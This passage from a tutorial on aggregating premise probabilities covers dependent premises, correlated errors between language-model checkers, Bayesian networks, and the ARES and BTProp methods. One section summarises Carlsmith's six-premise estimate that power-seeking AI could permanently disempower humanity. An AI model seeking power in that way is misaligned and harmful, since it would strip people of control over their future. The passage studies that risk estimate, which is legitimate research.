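Premises can be dependent because the facts they describe are connected. If the county runs short of money, it may buy too little of the drug and also lay off the nurses who remind patients to take it, so P2 and P3 would tend to be false together. Premises can also be dependent because of how someone checked them. Even if supply and patients' habits are unrelated, a careless county report could be wrong about both.

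In both cases, learning that one premise is false should lower the auditor's confidence in the other, so the arithmetic is the same, but the remedies differ. A second report by someone else would help if the auditor is worried about careless reporting, while a worry about the budget means the auditor needs to find out about it.

The chain rule covers both kinds of dependence:

P(all four true) = P(P1) × P(P2 | P1) × P(P3 | P1 and P2) × P(P4 | P1, P2 and P3)

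The probability that all the premises are true is the product of the probabilities each would have if the earlier ones were true. This rule holds for any set of premises, and when they are independent, it is the same as multiplying their individual probabilities.

King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* that the order of the claims doesn't affect the result if the conditional probabilities are exact, but can if they are estimates. The auditor can use this to catch mistakes. Since P2 and P3 both have a probability of 0.90, the probability of P3 given P2 must equal that of P2 given P3. If a model estimates one at 0.95 and the other at 0.85, at least one estimate is wrong.

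### The county report

Suppose the county report is reliable with probability 0.9. If it is reliable, P2 and P3 are each true with probability 0.97, and if it isn't, each is true with probability 0.27. Suppose also that P2 and P3 are independent given whether the report is reliable.

| | Report reliable (0.9) | Report unreliable (0.1) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| P2 true | 0.97 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
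| P3 true | 0.97 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| Both true | 0.941 | 0.073 | 0.854 |

Each premise still has a probability of 0.90, but the probability that both are true is 0.854 instead of 0.81. The chain rule gives the same answer. If P2 is true, the probability that the report is reliable rises from 0.90 to 0.97, which raises the probability of P3 from 0.90 to 0.949. The probability that both premises are true is therefore 0.90 × 0.949 = 0.854.

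If P1 and P4 are independent of P2 and P3 and of each other, the figure for the whole memo is 0.95 × 0.854 × 0.70 = 0.57. The change is small because most of the doubt comes from P4. Even if P2 and P3 were always both true or both false, the figure would only be 0.60.

The comparison holds each premise at 0.90, but a second, independent report confirming P3 would raise that premise's score, so the comparison doesn't show that relying on one report makes the memo safer. The shared source also makes the report worth checking. The memo's figure would rise to 0.63 if the auditor found the report reliable and drop to 0.05 if the auditor found it unreliable.

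Dependence can also lower the figure. Suppose the trial's patients were mostly frail people in their eighties, and nurses gave them every dose. If the county's patients resemble them (P4), the trial's result is more relevant, but they are more likely to forget their pills at home. Say P3 has a probability of 0.87 if P4 is true and 0.97 if it is false, which averages to 0.90. The probability that both are true is then 0.70 × 0.87 = 0.61, compared with 0.63 under independence. If nothing else is dependent, the memo's figure falls from 0.54 to 0.52.

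### Why convergent reasons suffer

Positive dependence makes linked premises more likely to be true together, but it also makes convergent reasons more likely to fail together. For any two claims A and B:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

If the separate probabilities stay fixed, any increase in the probability that both reasons succeed lowers the probability that at least one does by the same amount. For example, two independent reasons that would each establish a conclusion with probability 0.90 give 0.99 under the formula for convergent reasons. If they both depend on a report like the county's, the probability that both succeed is 0.854, and the result is 0.90 + 0.90 − 0.854 = 0.946. The dependence raises the probability that both reasons fail from 1% to 5.4%.

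Safety engineers have studied this problem because some standards recommend supporting a safety claim with two different arguments, or "legs". In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) analyse an idealised software system that is supposed to fail less than once in a thousand uses. One leg is testing, which needs an oracle to tell whether each output is right. The other is a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. The testing leg fails if the oracle is wrong, and the proof is of little use if the specification is wrong. These doubts are probably related, since someone who misunderstood what the system should do could get both the oracle and the specification wrong.

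Littlewood and Wright model the two legs with a Bayesian network, a diagram of which uncertain quantities depend directly on which others. They focus on the best case, where the tests find no failures and the proof succeeds. In one reasonably plausible example, adding the second leg cuts the doubt about the claim to a third. That is a useful gain, but they warn against assuming that two legs that each give 90% confidence will together give 99%.

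They also found that a second leg can be entirely supportive and still reduce confidence. To see how this could happen, suppose there are 100 safe systems and 100 unsafe ones. Of the safe systems, 90 pass the tests, 50 pass the proof (proofs are hard to complete), and 45 pass both. Of the unsafe systems, 20 pass both because both legs rely on a faulty specification, and the other 80 fail both.

| Evidence | Safe systems | Unsafe systems | Probability that the system is safe |
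|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Passed the tests | 90 | 20 | 0.82 |
| Passed the proof | 50 | 20 | 0.71 |
| Passed both | 45 | 20 | 0.69 |

Passing the tests or passing the proof, taken alone, raises confidence that a system is safe. But among systems that pass the tests, every unsafe one also passes the proof, while only half of the safe ones do. Passing the proof therefore lowers confidence in a system that has already passed the tests. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether such cases arise when real experts judge real systems.

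The same issue affects safety cases for advanced AI systems, which are arguments that a system is safe. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) predicts that high confidence in a safety case's individual claims will be very hard to reach, and that high confidence in the whole argument will be harder still. It notes that its results assume the claims are independent and all required, and that several diverse sub-arguments might give higher confidence. The gain depends on whether those sub-arguments can fail for the same reason.

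### Language models that make the same mistakes

An auditor might try to get independent opinions by asking several language models to check the same premise. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how independent such opinions are, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On Helm, which had 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

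Some of the agreement above chance may come from wrong options that would tempt anyone. But models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and design. Choosing the best models from different companies therefore protects less against shared errors than it seems to.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more agreement on legal questions, where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made independent errors, a majority would be right more than 99% of the time. Shared errors may not be the only reason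 the vote lost to the best model, since a vote also counts weak and strong models equally.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82 among the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If the three models' errors are equally large and have the average correlation of 0.77, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only about 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent. Part of the correlation is unavoidable because an event that nobody could have foreseen produces the same error in every forecast.

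In the earlier example of Bayes' theorem, a pass from one checker raised a premise's probability from 0.8 to 0.95. A pass from a second checker with the same error rates and independent errors would raise it to 0.99. But suppose the second checker passes 95% of the true claims that the first passed and 60% of the false ones. Its pass then raises the probability only to 0.97.

The studies above compare different models on the same question, but a single model that checks every premise may make related errors on different premises. It might give county reports too much weight, which would affect P2 and P3, or be too lenient in general, which would inflate all four scores. Even small errors of this kind matter, because the auditor can't expect them to cancel out.

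The memo's author is also a language model, and the mistakes it makes may be the ones the checker misses. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model as the judge and counting other models' answers as correct when they matched its own. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because shared wrong answers counted as right, and the effect was often larger for models from the same company as the judge. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, which lost credit when they were right and the judge was wrong.

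An auditor should therefore avoid a checker closely related to the model that wrote the memo. For P2 and P3, finding a second source, such as the wholesaler's delivery records, would probably help more than asking a second model to read the same county report.

### Splitting one doubt into two

Multiplication can also go wrong when a checker splits a premise into overlapping parts. P4, that the trial's patients resemble the county's, has a probability of 0.70. Suppose the checker replaces it with two claims: the patients are of similar age (0.72) and in similar health (0.75). Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.54, which is too low because both doubts come mainly from the possibility that the trial enrolled younger people, who also tend to be healthier. If the ages match, the patients' health almost certainly matches too, say with probability 0.97. The probability that both claims are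 true is therefore 0.72 × 0.97, or about 0.70.

The chain rule gives 0.72 × 0.97 = 0.70, so splitting the premise changes nothing. Multiplying the two scores instead counts the doubt about the patients' age twice. It gives 0.72 × 0.75 = 0.54 and lowers the figure for the whole memo from 0.54 to 0.42.

Both scores are correct in this example, so better calibration wouldn't help. Removing redundant premises isn't enough either, because neither claim implies the other. The auditor should keep P4 whole or ask for the probability of similar health given that the ages match.

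This can happen whenever a model does the splitting. King and colleagues have a model break down the claim that an AI agent has completed its task into narrower claims that must all be true. Another prompt scores each of them, and the program multiplies the scores. In one example, an agent had to enrol an employee in health insurance, which involved steps such as opening a case, setting its status and notifying the employee. The claims about these steps scored between 0.93 and 0.96, but the combined score for the main objective was 0.71, and further claims about data integrity and company policy reduced the final score to 0.58. The agent had in fact succeeded. (One success doesn't prove that 0.58 was too low, since about half of tasks with that score should succeed.)

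To look for overlap, King and colleagues sampled 300 of these breakdowns and had three language models judge whether one claim in a pair implied or contradicted the other. On average, this was true of 3% to 23% of the pairs, depending on the type of task and the models involved. The test would miss the claims about age and health, so it probably understates how often the same doubt applies to more than one claim.

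Even so, multiplication worked fairly well in their tests. On one set of office tasks, its expected calibration error was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the lower Fréchet bound, 0.28 for the upper bound and 0.51 for the plain average. This doesn't show that the claims were independent, because if the individual scores were too high, counting some doubts twice could have partly corrected for that.

### Is independence a reasonable default?

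An auditor often doesn't know how two premises are related. Pollock (2007), in *Probable Probabilities*, argues that it is then reasonable to assume they are independent until there is evidence against it. If two premises have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, the Fréchet bounds on the probability that both are true are 0.3 and 0.6, and assuming independence gives 0.42.

Pollock starts from the fact that nobody can know every relevant probability. A complete description of how 300 simple claims depend on one another would need about 10⁹⁰ numbers, more than the estimated number of particles in the universe. People still reason about problems of this size, so they must have some way of filling in the probabilities they don't know. Pollock claims that assuming independence can be justified mathematically, because in a certain sense it gives the right result with probability 1.

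A simple case shows why this is plausible. Take a million people, and choose any 700,000 to have one property and any 600,000 to have another. There is an enormous number of ways to do this, and in nearly all of them very close to 42% of the people have both properties. Someone who knows only the two percentages should therefore expect about 42%. (Pollock's rejection of multiplication in his defence of the weakest-link principle concerned degrees of justification, which he thinks are not probabilities, so the two positions are compatible.)

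This default is weak for auditors because they usually know more than the percentages. The memo's premises concern the same drug and the same county, and two of them rely on the same report. Information like this overrides Pollock's default, so an auditor should look for shared sources and causes before relying on the default.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) discusses the same default in mathematics, where it produces good guesses about statements nobody can prove. One example is the number of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to a large number *N* is prime with probability about 1 ÷ ln *N*. If we treat "*x* is prime" and "*x* + 2 is prime" as independent, both are true with probability 1 ÷ (ln *N*)², so there should be about *N* ÷ (ln *N*)² twin primes up to *N*. But if *x* is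 an odd prime, *x* + 2 is also odd, which makes it more likely to be prime. Allowing for this and the other known connections raises the estimate by about 30%.

The same reasoning fails for *x* and *x* + 1. One of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only pair in which both are prime is 2 and 3. Yet the reasoning gives about *N* ÷ (ln *N*)² such pairs up to *N*, and infinitely many overall with probability 1.

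Christiano and colleagues point out that a calculated probability covers chance but not the possibility that someone will notice a connection and have to redo the calculation. The memo's 0.54 likewise leaves out the possibility that the auditor has missed a dependence, so it helps to report the range of 0.45 to 0.70 beside it. Correcting for one dependence doesn't guarantee a better estimate, because a second one may work in the opposite direction.

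No one has yet turned the presumption into a precise general rule. Christiano and colleagues list six properties such a rule should have, for example that irrelevant arguments shouldn't change its estimates, and say they know of no rule that has all six. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes a further requirement, that the rule shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. For example, an auditor who knows that their independence assumptions usually produce figures that are too low should already have raised those figures.

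### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses the chain rule to estimate the probability that, by 2070, AI systems seeking power will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He gives each of six premises a probability, assuming that all the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability given the earlier premises | All premises so far |
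|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and understand how to gain power | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great harm, for example over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
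| 5. This leaves nearly all of humanity permanently without power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith presents the result of about 5% as unstable. Low and high estimates for the premises gave results from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

Because the probabilities are conditional, multiplying them doesn't assume that the premises are independent. For example, Carlsmith says that the probability of premise 4 rises a lot once we assume premises 2 and 3, since people are then likely to be building systems that are both dangerous and tempting to use. Someone who estimated the probability of premise 4 without assuming premises 2 and 3 would get too low a figure.

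Critics call a common error in such estimates the "multiple-stage fallacy", a name Carlsmith attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Carlsmith discusses three ways it could affect his estimate. First, people may struggle to imagine that the earlier premises are true, and so treat the premises as less closely related than they are. Second, people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises lowers the result. Third, the conclusion could be true even if some premises are false.

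Small biases of the first two kinds would change the result substantially. If each of the first five probabilities were ten percentage points higher, the result would be 12% instead of 5%. Carlsmith later revised his estimate in the direction the critics would expect, but that doesn't confirm their diagnosis, because new evidence or arguments could also have changed his mind.

Carlsmith accepts the third point and treats his result as a lower bound for catastrophes of this type. He says he would add perhaps one or two percentage points for scenarios that don't fit all the premises. On the other two, he replies that an argument with fewer premises can hide how many things have to happen, and that some conclusions do depend on many conditions. A bias in one method also doesn't show that another, such as guessing the final probability directly, is more accurate.

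He also tried a shorter version with three premises, which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product is again about 5%. The 35% is for the claim about how hard it is to build safe systems, which he gave 40% in the longer version. It is lower because the shorter version doesn't first assume strong incentives, which make people more willing to deploy risky systems. He also restated the premises as ways that things could go well, and got about a 95% chance that humanity avoids this kind of catastrophe.

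This agreement is only weak evidence against the fallacy, as Carlsmith admits, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises. A better test would give the short and long versions to different groups, neither of which had seen the other version. If the group with six premises consistently gave lower results, that would be evidence of the bias, though it wouldn't show which group was closer to the truth.

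## From premises to conclusion with Bayesian models

The probability that all four of the drug memo's required premises are true is about 0.54, or 0.57 once the auditor allows for the shared county report. This is not the probability that drug X will cut admissions, because the drug could fail to cut them even if all four premises are true, and could cut them even if one is false. Carlsmith dealt with the second possibility by treating the product of his probabilities as a lower bound, while the law of total probability accounts for both.

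### The total-probability formula

Either all the required premises are true or at least one is false. If C is the conclusion, then:

P(C) = P(C | all premises true) × P(all true) + P(C | some premise false) × P(some false)

The first term on the right starts with the inference strength. The second starts with what we can call the failure case, the probability that the conclusion is true even though a premise is false. Suppose the memo's inference strength is 0.8, because the benefit may take longer than a year and doctors may prefer an older drug, and its failure case is 0.2. With independent premises:

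P(C) = 0.8 × 0.54 + 0.2 × 0.46 = 0.52

So the memo's claims average 0.94, but its conclusion is little better than a coin toss.

The probability of C in the failure case, when some premise is false, is usually the hardest of these numbers to estimate. An auditor who knows nothing about it can set it to 0 and then to 1, which puts P(C) between 0.43 and 0.89. The width of that range, 0.46, is the probability that some premise is false, so the estimate matters less as the premises become more probable. The table keeps the inference strength at 0.8 and varies the other two inputs. Its outer columns use the Fréchet bounds for the memo's premises.

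| Failure case | All true: 0.45 | All true: 0.54 | All true: 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

With a failure case of 0.2, complete ignorance about how the premises depend on one another moves the answer only from 0.47 to 0.62. We can see why by rearranging the formula:

P(C) = failure case + (inference strength − failure case) × P(all true)

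For the memo, the conclusion's probability is 0.2 + 0.6 × P(all true), so raising the joint probability of the premises by 0.10 raises that of the conclusion by 0.06. If the inference strength equaled the conclusion's probability in the failure case, checking the premises would not change confidence in the conclusion.

### When a premise turns out to be false

A single failure case combines different kinds of failure. The drug may still work if the trial's patients differ from the county's (P4), but it almost certainly won't if the county can't supply it (P2). Suppose the conclusion has a probability of 0.35 when only P4 is false and 0.05 when P1, P2 or P3 is false. If the premises are independent, these two kinds of failure are about equally likely, so the probabilities average to the 0.2 in the formula.

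The separate numbers let us calculate the effect of refuting a premise. If the auditor learns that P4 is false, the conclusion's probability falls from 0.52 to 0.28, whereas learning that P2 is false lowers it to 0.05. The memo's argument fails either way, but only the second finding gives the official a strong reason to think the conclusion is false, because the conclusion could be true without P4 but needs P2 or something very close to it.

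King and colleagues try to remove this difference by instructing the model to break the claim that an AI agent completed its task into "necessary-and-sufficient success conditions". If the conditions are necessary and sufficient, the inference strength is 1 and the failure case is 0, so the probability that all the conditions hold is also the probability of the main claim. People can write such conditions for a task like enrolling an employee in health insurance, but nobody can write ones that guarantee a fall in hospital admissions.

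### Why the calculation needs a prior

The inference strength of 0.8 can't come from the premises alone. *Probabilification* (1998) demonstrates this with an example from a textbook by Stephen Thomas. A bag contains 50 well-mixed marbles, and the first 48 that someone draws at random are all clear glass. Thomas rates the inference that the last two are also clear as strong. But the answer depends on who filled the bag:

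- If someone filled it from a single-colour batch, the last two marbles are clear with probability 1.
- If someone filled it at random from a huge stock in which a share *r* of the marbles are clear, the probability is *r*². With half the stock clear, that is 0.25.
- If a travelling gambler who has read Thomas's book always slips in an odd marble, the probability is 0.

Thomas's reasoning relies on the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, but we want the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. His reasoning is tempting because, if one of the 50 marbles were odd, a random draw of 48 would miss it only 4% of the time. Drawing 48 clear marbles therefore multiplies the odds of "all clear" against "one odd marble" by 25. But if bags with one odd marble were a hundred times as common as all-clear bags, and there were no other kinds, the probability that the bag is all clear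 would still be only 0.2.

The memo's inference depends on a prior in the same way. Suppose the official gives the conclusion a probability of 0.25 before hearing the premises, and learning that all four were true would multiply her odds by 12. Her odds would go from 3 to 1 against to 4 to 1 in favour, or a probability of 0.8. A colleague who starts at 0.10 and agrees about the factor of 12 would reach only 0.57. Because their priors differ, they can disagree about the drug even if they agree on every premise and on how strongly the premises support the conclusion.

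### Bayesian networks

When an argument has shared sources and several kinds of failure, a Bayesian network like Littlewood and Wright's is easier to manage than a single formula. Each node is a claim that is true or false, and arrows run from each claim to the claims that depend directly on it. Each node's conditional probability table gives the probability that its claim is true for every combination of truth values of the claims with arrows into it.

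The memo's network has six nodes. Arrows run from the reliability of the county report to P2 and P3, and from all four premises to the conclusion. The conclusion's table has 16 rows, but the three numbers above (0.80, 0.35 and 0.05) are enough to fill it. In general, describing how six true-or-false claims depend on one another takes 63 numbers. This network needs at most 23, because claims with no arrow between them don't affect each other directly.

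With the earlier figures for the report, the network gives the conclusion a probability of 0.55. That probability rises to 0.60 if the auditor then finds the report reliable, and drops to 0.09 if the auditor finds it unreliable.

Updating also works backwards, from the conclusion to the premises. Suppose the county goes ahead and admissions don't fall. The probability that P4 is false rises from 0.30 to 0.47, since a mismatch between the patients would explain the result. Then the auditor learns that the county never managed to supply the drug. That fully explains the result, so the probability that P4 is false returns to 0.30. Statisticians call this explaining away. Two possible causes are independent at first, but once we observe their common effect, evidence for one lowers the probability of the other.

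Evidence for a premise can stop supporting it in the same way. In the earlier example of Bayes' theorem, a "supported" verdict raised a premise's probability from 0.8 to 0.95. If the auditor then discovers that the checker relied on a web page that copied the memo, the probability returns to 0.8. The copying explains the verdict, since the checker would have passed the claim whether or not it was true. A plain list of scores has no place to record this discovery.

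For a small network, a program can go through every combination of true and false claims and add up the probabilities. The memo has 64 combinations, and each new claim doubles that number, so larger networks need a shortcut. *Plato's Cave* (2026) describes the standard one, belief propagation, in which each node passes a summary of its evidence to its neighbours until every node has a probability. The results are exact for networks without loops and approximate for many others.

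Filling in the tables is the harder problem. Some researchers now ask language models for the entries, but even an exact calculation can't correct wrong ones. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) warns that errors in the structure or in the stated probabilities can affect the final estimates.

### The Bayesian account of argument strength

In *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, the psychologists Hahn and Oaksford (2006) propose Bayesian probability as a general standard for judging arguments. They distinguish how convinced an argument leaves us, which is the conclusion's probability after the argument, from how much the argument changes our minds. One measure of that change is the likelihood ratio, the factor by which the argument multiplies the conclusion's odds. In the case of the official and her colleague, this factor is 12.

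The distinction explains what is wrong with "God exists, because God exists". The argument is valid, and a believer will be certain of its conclusion, but it changes nobody's mind. The distinction also limits how far people can reasonably disagree, because two people with different priors should still rank a set of reasons in the same order unless they also disagree about the reasons themselves. An official could therefore ask for both the confidence in the conclusion, 0.52, and a measure of how much of that is due to the memo.

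Much of the case for Bayesian models rests on their treatment of traditional fallacies. Textbooks reject arguments from ignorance, such as "ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't". But "drug A is not toxic, because tests found no toxic effects" has a similar form and can be a good argument. Suppose a test detects 70% of toxic drugs and clears 95% of safe ones, and that half of all the drugs tested are toxic. A drug that tests positive is then toxic with probability 0.93. The negative argument is weaker, but a negative result still raises the probability that a drug is safe from 0.5 to 0.76. The ghost argument fails because no test would reliably detect ghosts if they existed and because most of us start with a low prior probability that they exist.

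People's judgements follow this pattern at least roughly. Oaksford and Hahn (2004) found in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* that people rate some arguments from ignorance as stronger than others, which a rule that rejects all such arguments can't explain. Hahn and Oaksford (2007) extended the experiments to three fallacies, including circular arguments, in *The rationality of informal argumentation*.

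A later study that Hahn co-wrote examined how people can be "damned by faint praise". If a reference for James mentions only that he is punctual and polite, readers may think less of him, although both remarks are positive. The study's Bayesian model takes into account what a well-informed writer would have mentioned, and it matched people's judgements well without any parameters fitted to the data. By the same reasoning, if an AI-written memo praises a trial's size but never mentions how large the effect was, the omission is a reason for doubt.

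These experiments show that the theory describes some human judgements. The separate case for using it as a standard rests mainly on the argument that someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability can be led into bets they are certain to lose.

### The objection that nobody has the numbers

The argumentation theorists Walton and Robert Ennis object that putting exact numbers on premises is often impossible or unhelpful. Hahn and Oaksford reply that the numbers can be as coarse as the problem allows, just as we can measure a table to the nearest centimetre. A reader could use five values, such as 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, or could use ranges. A sensitivity analysis, which varies the inputs to see how much the answer changes, then shows whether more precision is necessary.

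For the memo, suppose the inference strength is between 0.7 and 0.9, the failure case is between 0.1 and 0.3, and the joint probability of the premises is anywhere between its Fréchet bounds. The conclusion's probability is then between 0.37 and 0.72. This range rules out 0.94 as a measure of confidence in the conclusion, but it includes values on both sides of 0.5, so it doesn't settle whether the drug is more likely than not to work. The reply is therefore a good defence of the method, but the method won't always give a useful answer.

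Complete ignorance is a harder case. A common rule is to give equal probabilities to possibilities that we have no reason to distinguish, but the resulting probabilities depend on how we describe the possibilities. Suppose an urn contains white balls and coloured balls in unknown proportions, and the coloured balls are half red and half blue. The probability of drawing white is 1/2 if the possibilities are white and coloured, but 1/3 if they are white, red and blue. Hahn and Oaksford respond that nobody can be equally ignorant about everything, since any opinion about one claim commits us to opinions about others. They add that the choice of prior often stops mattering, because people with different priors converge as evidence accumulates, unless someone starts at exactly 0 or 1.

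That second point helps the county official less, since she has only one memo and one decision to make. If two reasonable priors lead to different decisions, she should know that before she buys the drug, and a Bayesian calculation at least lets her see the disagreement.

### ARES

Arguments written by language models often have several steps, and an error in one can make the later ones worthless. Suppose a model copies a number wrongly while solving an equation, then does the rest of the algebra correctly. A judge that reads the whole solution may approve the last step because it follows from the one before. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) calls such a step a propagated error and proposes a method, ARES (Autoregressive Reasoning Entailment Stability), to catch it.

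ARES separates the base claims, which the argument starts from, from the derived claims, which it infers. A language model acts as the entailment model, which estimates the probability that a set of claims entails another claim. The procedure is:

1. Keep each base claim at random, with a probability equal to its prior. A premise at 0.70 stays in 70% of the samples.
2. Ask the entailment model how strongly the kept claims entail the first derived claim, and record the answer.
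3. Add that derived claim to the kept set with a probability equal to the answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each later claim, using only the claims kept so far.
5. Run the whole procedure many times and average the recorded answers for each derived claim.

The average estimates the claim's entailment stability:

score = sum over all possible kept sets of P(kept set) × P(the kept set entails the claim)

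For *n* base claims with priors *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, let αᵢ be 1 if claim *i* is kept and 0 if it is dropped. The probability of a particular selection is the product over all base claims of:

*p*ᵢ^αᵢ × (1 − *p*ᵢ)^(1 − αᵢ)

The second exponent in the paper's equation 4 is misprinted as αᵢ and should be 1 − αᵢ. As printed, the equation gives a claim with a prior of 0.9 a weight of 0.09 when kept and 1 when dropped. The paper's algorithm samples the claims correctly.

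Sampling is necessary because the number of possible selections doubles with every claim, and 30 claims already have over a billion. You and colleagues prove how many samples are enough. For *m* derived claims, if

*N* ≥ ln(2*m*/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every estimated score is within ε of its exact value. With ten derived claims and both δ and ε set to 0.1, this requires 265 samples. Halving ε quadruples the number. In practice the program reuses answers when the same question comes up again, and it needed only 3% to 31% of the theoretical number of samples.

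This guarantee covers only sampling error. If the entailment model is wrong, more samples bring the estimate closer to the wrong score. The conversion from words to numbers also makes the model look more certain than it is, because "very likely" counts as 1.0 and "likely" as 0.8. A long chain of steps each rated "very likely" would therefore lose no confidence.

You et al. tested ARES on four sets of reasoning chains. PRMBench contains mathematical solutions, and DeltaBench contains long chains of reasoning by language models. The team built ClaimTrees from rules such as "if I have AZ, I can derive DG", leaving out one rule so that every step after the gap is unsound. Their recipe test leaves out an ingredient in the same way. The table gives each method's F1 score, averaged over sound and unsound steps. The plain judge reads the whole chain at once.

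| Test | Plain judge, GPT-4o-mini | ARES, GPT-4o-mini | Plain judge, Qwen3-4B | ARES, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench | 0.643 | 0.640 | 0.675 | 0.636 |
| DeltaBench | 0.381 | 0.708 | 0.494 | 0.498 |
| ClaimTrees | 0.628 | 0.903 | 0.502 | 0.723 |
| Recipes | 0.530 | 0.633 | 0.366 | 0.517 |

ClaimTrees is the only test on which ARES beat the plain judge by more than 0.2 with both models. On its chains of 50 steps, ARES still scored 0.87 with GPT-4o-mini, while the judge fell to 0.39. But You and colleagues designed that test to contain propagated errors. On PRMBench the plain judge did as well or better, although the paper's text names ARES as the best method there with GPT-4o-mini. ARES's largest gain over the judge was on DeltaBench with GPT-4o-mini, but judging each step from all the earlier ones scored 0.699 there, almost the same as ARES. You and colleagues say that natural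 datasets contain few propagated errors and don't always label them, so the benefit for ordinary AI-written arguments is uncertain.

In another experiment, each method had to pick the correct solution from a pair in which one was correct and the other was an altered one from PRMBench. With only the final step's score, ARES was right 66% of the time and the judge 25%. With the average score of all the steps, ARES was right 73% of the time. The average can do better at this task because an error in any step lowers it, but that doesn't make it a better measure of confidence in the conclusion.

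ARES accepts a separate prior for each base claim, but the experiments barely tested it with doubtful premises. The main experiments set every prior to 0.95, and on ClaimTrees the probabilistic version did best when it kept every base claim. If an auditor entered the memo's four scores as priors, the formula would also treat the premises as independent.

ARES also treats a dropped premise as absent rather than false. If P1 to P3 are true and P4 is false, the drug memo's conclusion has a probability of 0.35. If P1 to P3 are true and P4 is missing, a reader who still gives P4 a probability of 0.70 would put the conclusion at 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.35 = 0.67. An entailment model that checks whether the remaining claims establish the conclusion might instead output 0, since none of them connects the trial to the county. If the model gave 0.8 with all four premises and 0 otherwise, ARES would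 score the conclusion at 0.43. The total-probability formula gives the same result if the conclusion's probability is 0 whenever a premise is false.

Haenni, Romeijn and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Logics and Probabilistic Networks*, define a claim's degree of support as the probability that the evidence entails it, and its degree of possibility as one minus the probability that the evidence entails its denial. These can serve as lower and upper bounds on the probability that the claim is true. In one of their examples the support is 0.54 and the possibility is 0.95, which means there are fairly good arguments for the claim and very few against it. A low ARES score, like low support, means that the argument has failed to establish its conclusion, which may still be true.

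### Belief Tree Propagation

ARES needs an argument whose steps are already written down. In *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM Hallucination Detection via Belief Tree Propagation*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead start from a single statement and have a language model generate related claims. Their method, BTProp, uses no outside sources. It relies on the model's confidence in each claim, which they assume is often wrong.

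The statement is the root of a tree. The model adds claims below it by splitting the statement into parts, writing premises that support or contradict it, or writing corrected versions with a different answer filled in. For premises and corrected versions, an entailment model labels the logical relation between each new claim and the one above it. The process can then repeat one level down.

Each claim in the tree has two variables: a hidden one for whether it is really true, and an observed one for the model's confidence. Hou and colleagues estimated how the two are related from 120 labelled examples. The model's confidence was at least 0.9 for 65% of the true statements, but also for 32% of the false ones. Such high confidence therefore only doubles the odds that a statement is true. (The paper's worked example attaches the 65% to false statements, which contradicts its own table.)

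One of their examples is the true statement that a star's temperature depends on its mass and energy, to which the model gives a confidence of only 0.1. From this alone, with a prior of 0.5, the statement has a probability of 0.29. Suppose the tree adds a claim that the statement entails, with a confidence of 0.95, and a claim that contradicts it, with a confidence of 0.05. If the statement is true, the first claim must be true and the second false. If it is false, the method gives each claim an even chance. The calculation, with the observed frequencies from the paper, is:

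- Statement true: 0.12 × 0.65 × 0.30 = 0.0234
- Statement false: 0.30 × (0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.32) × (0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 0.0306

The probability rises to 0.0234 ÷ (0.0234 + 0.0306) = 0.43. A second pair of claims like the first would raise it to 0.59. In a larger tree, the program repeats this calculation from the bottom up, so the evidence for each claim affects the root through the claims above it.

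The results are AUROC scores for telling false statements from true ones. SelfCheckGPT, the strongest alternative in most of these tests, samples more answers from the model and looks for contradictions.

| Test | Model | Asking once | SelfCheckGPT | BTProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FELM-Science | GPT-3.5 | 0.755 | 0.774 | 0.791 |
| FELM-Science | Llama 3 8B | 0.761 | 0.778 | 0.778 |
| FactCheckGPT | GPT-3.5 | 0.760 | 0.749 | 0.794 |
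| FactCheckGPT | Llama 3 8B | 0.719 | 0.725 | 0.739 |
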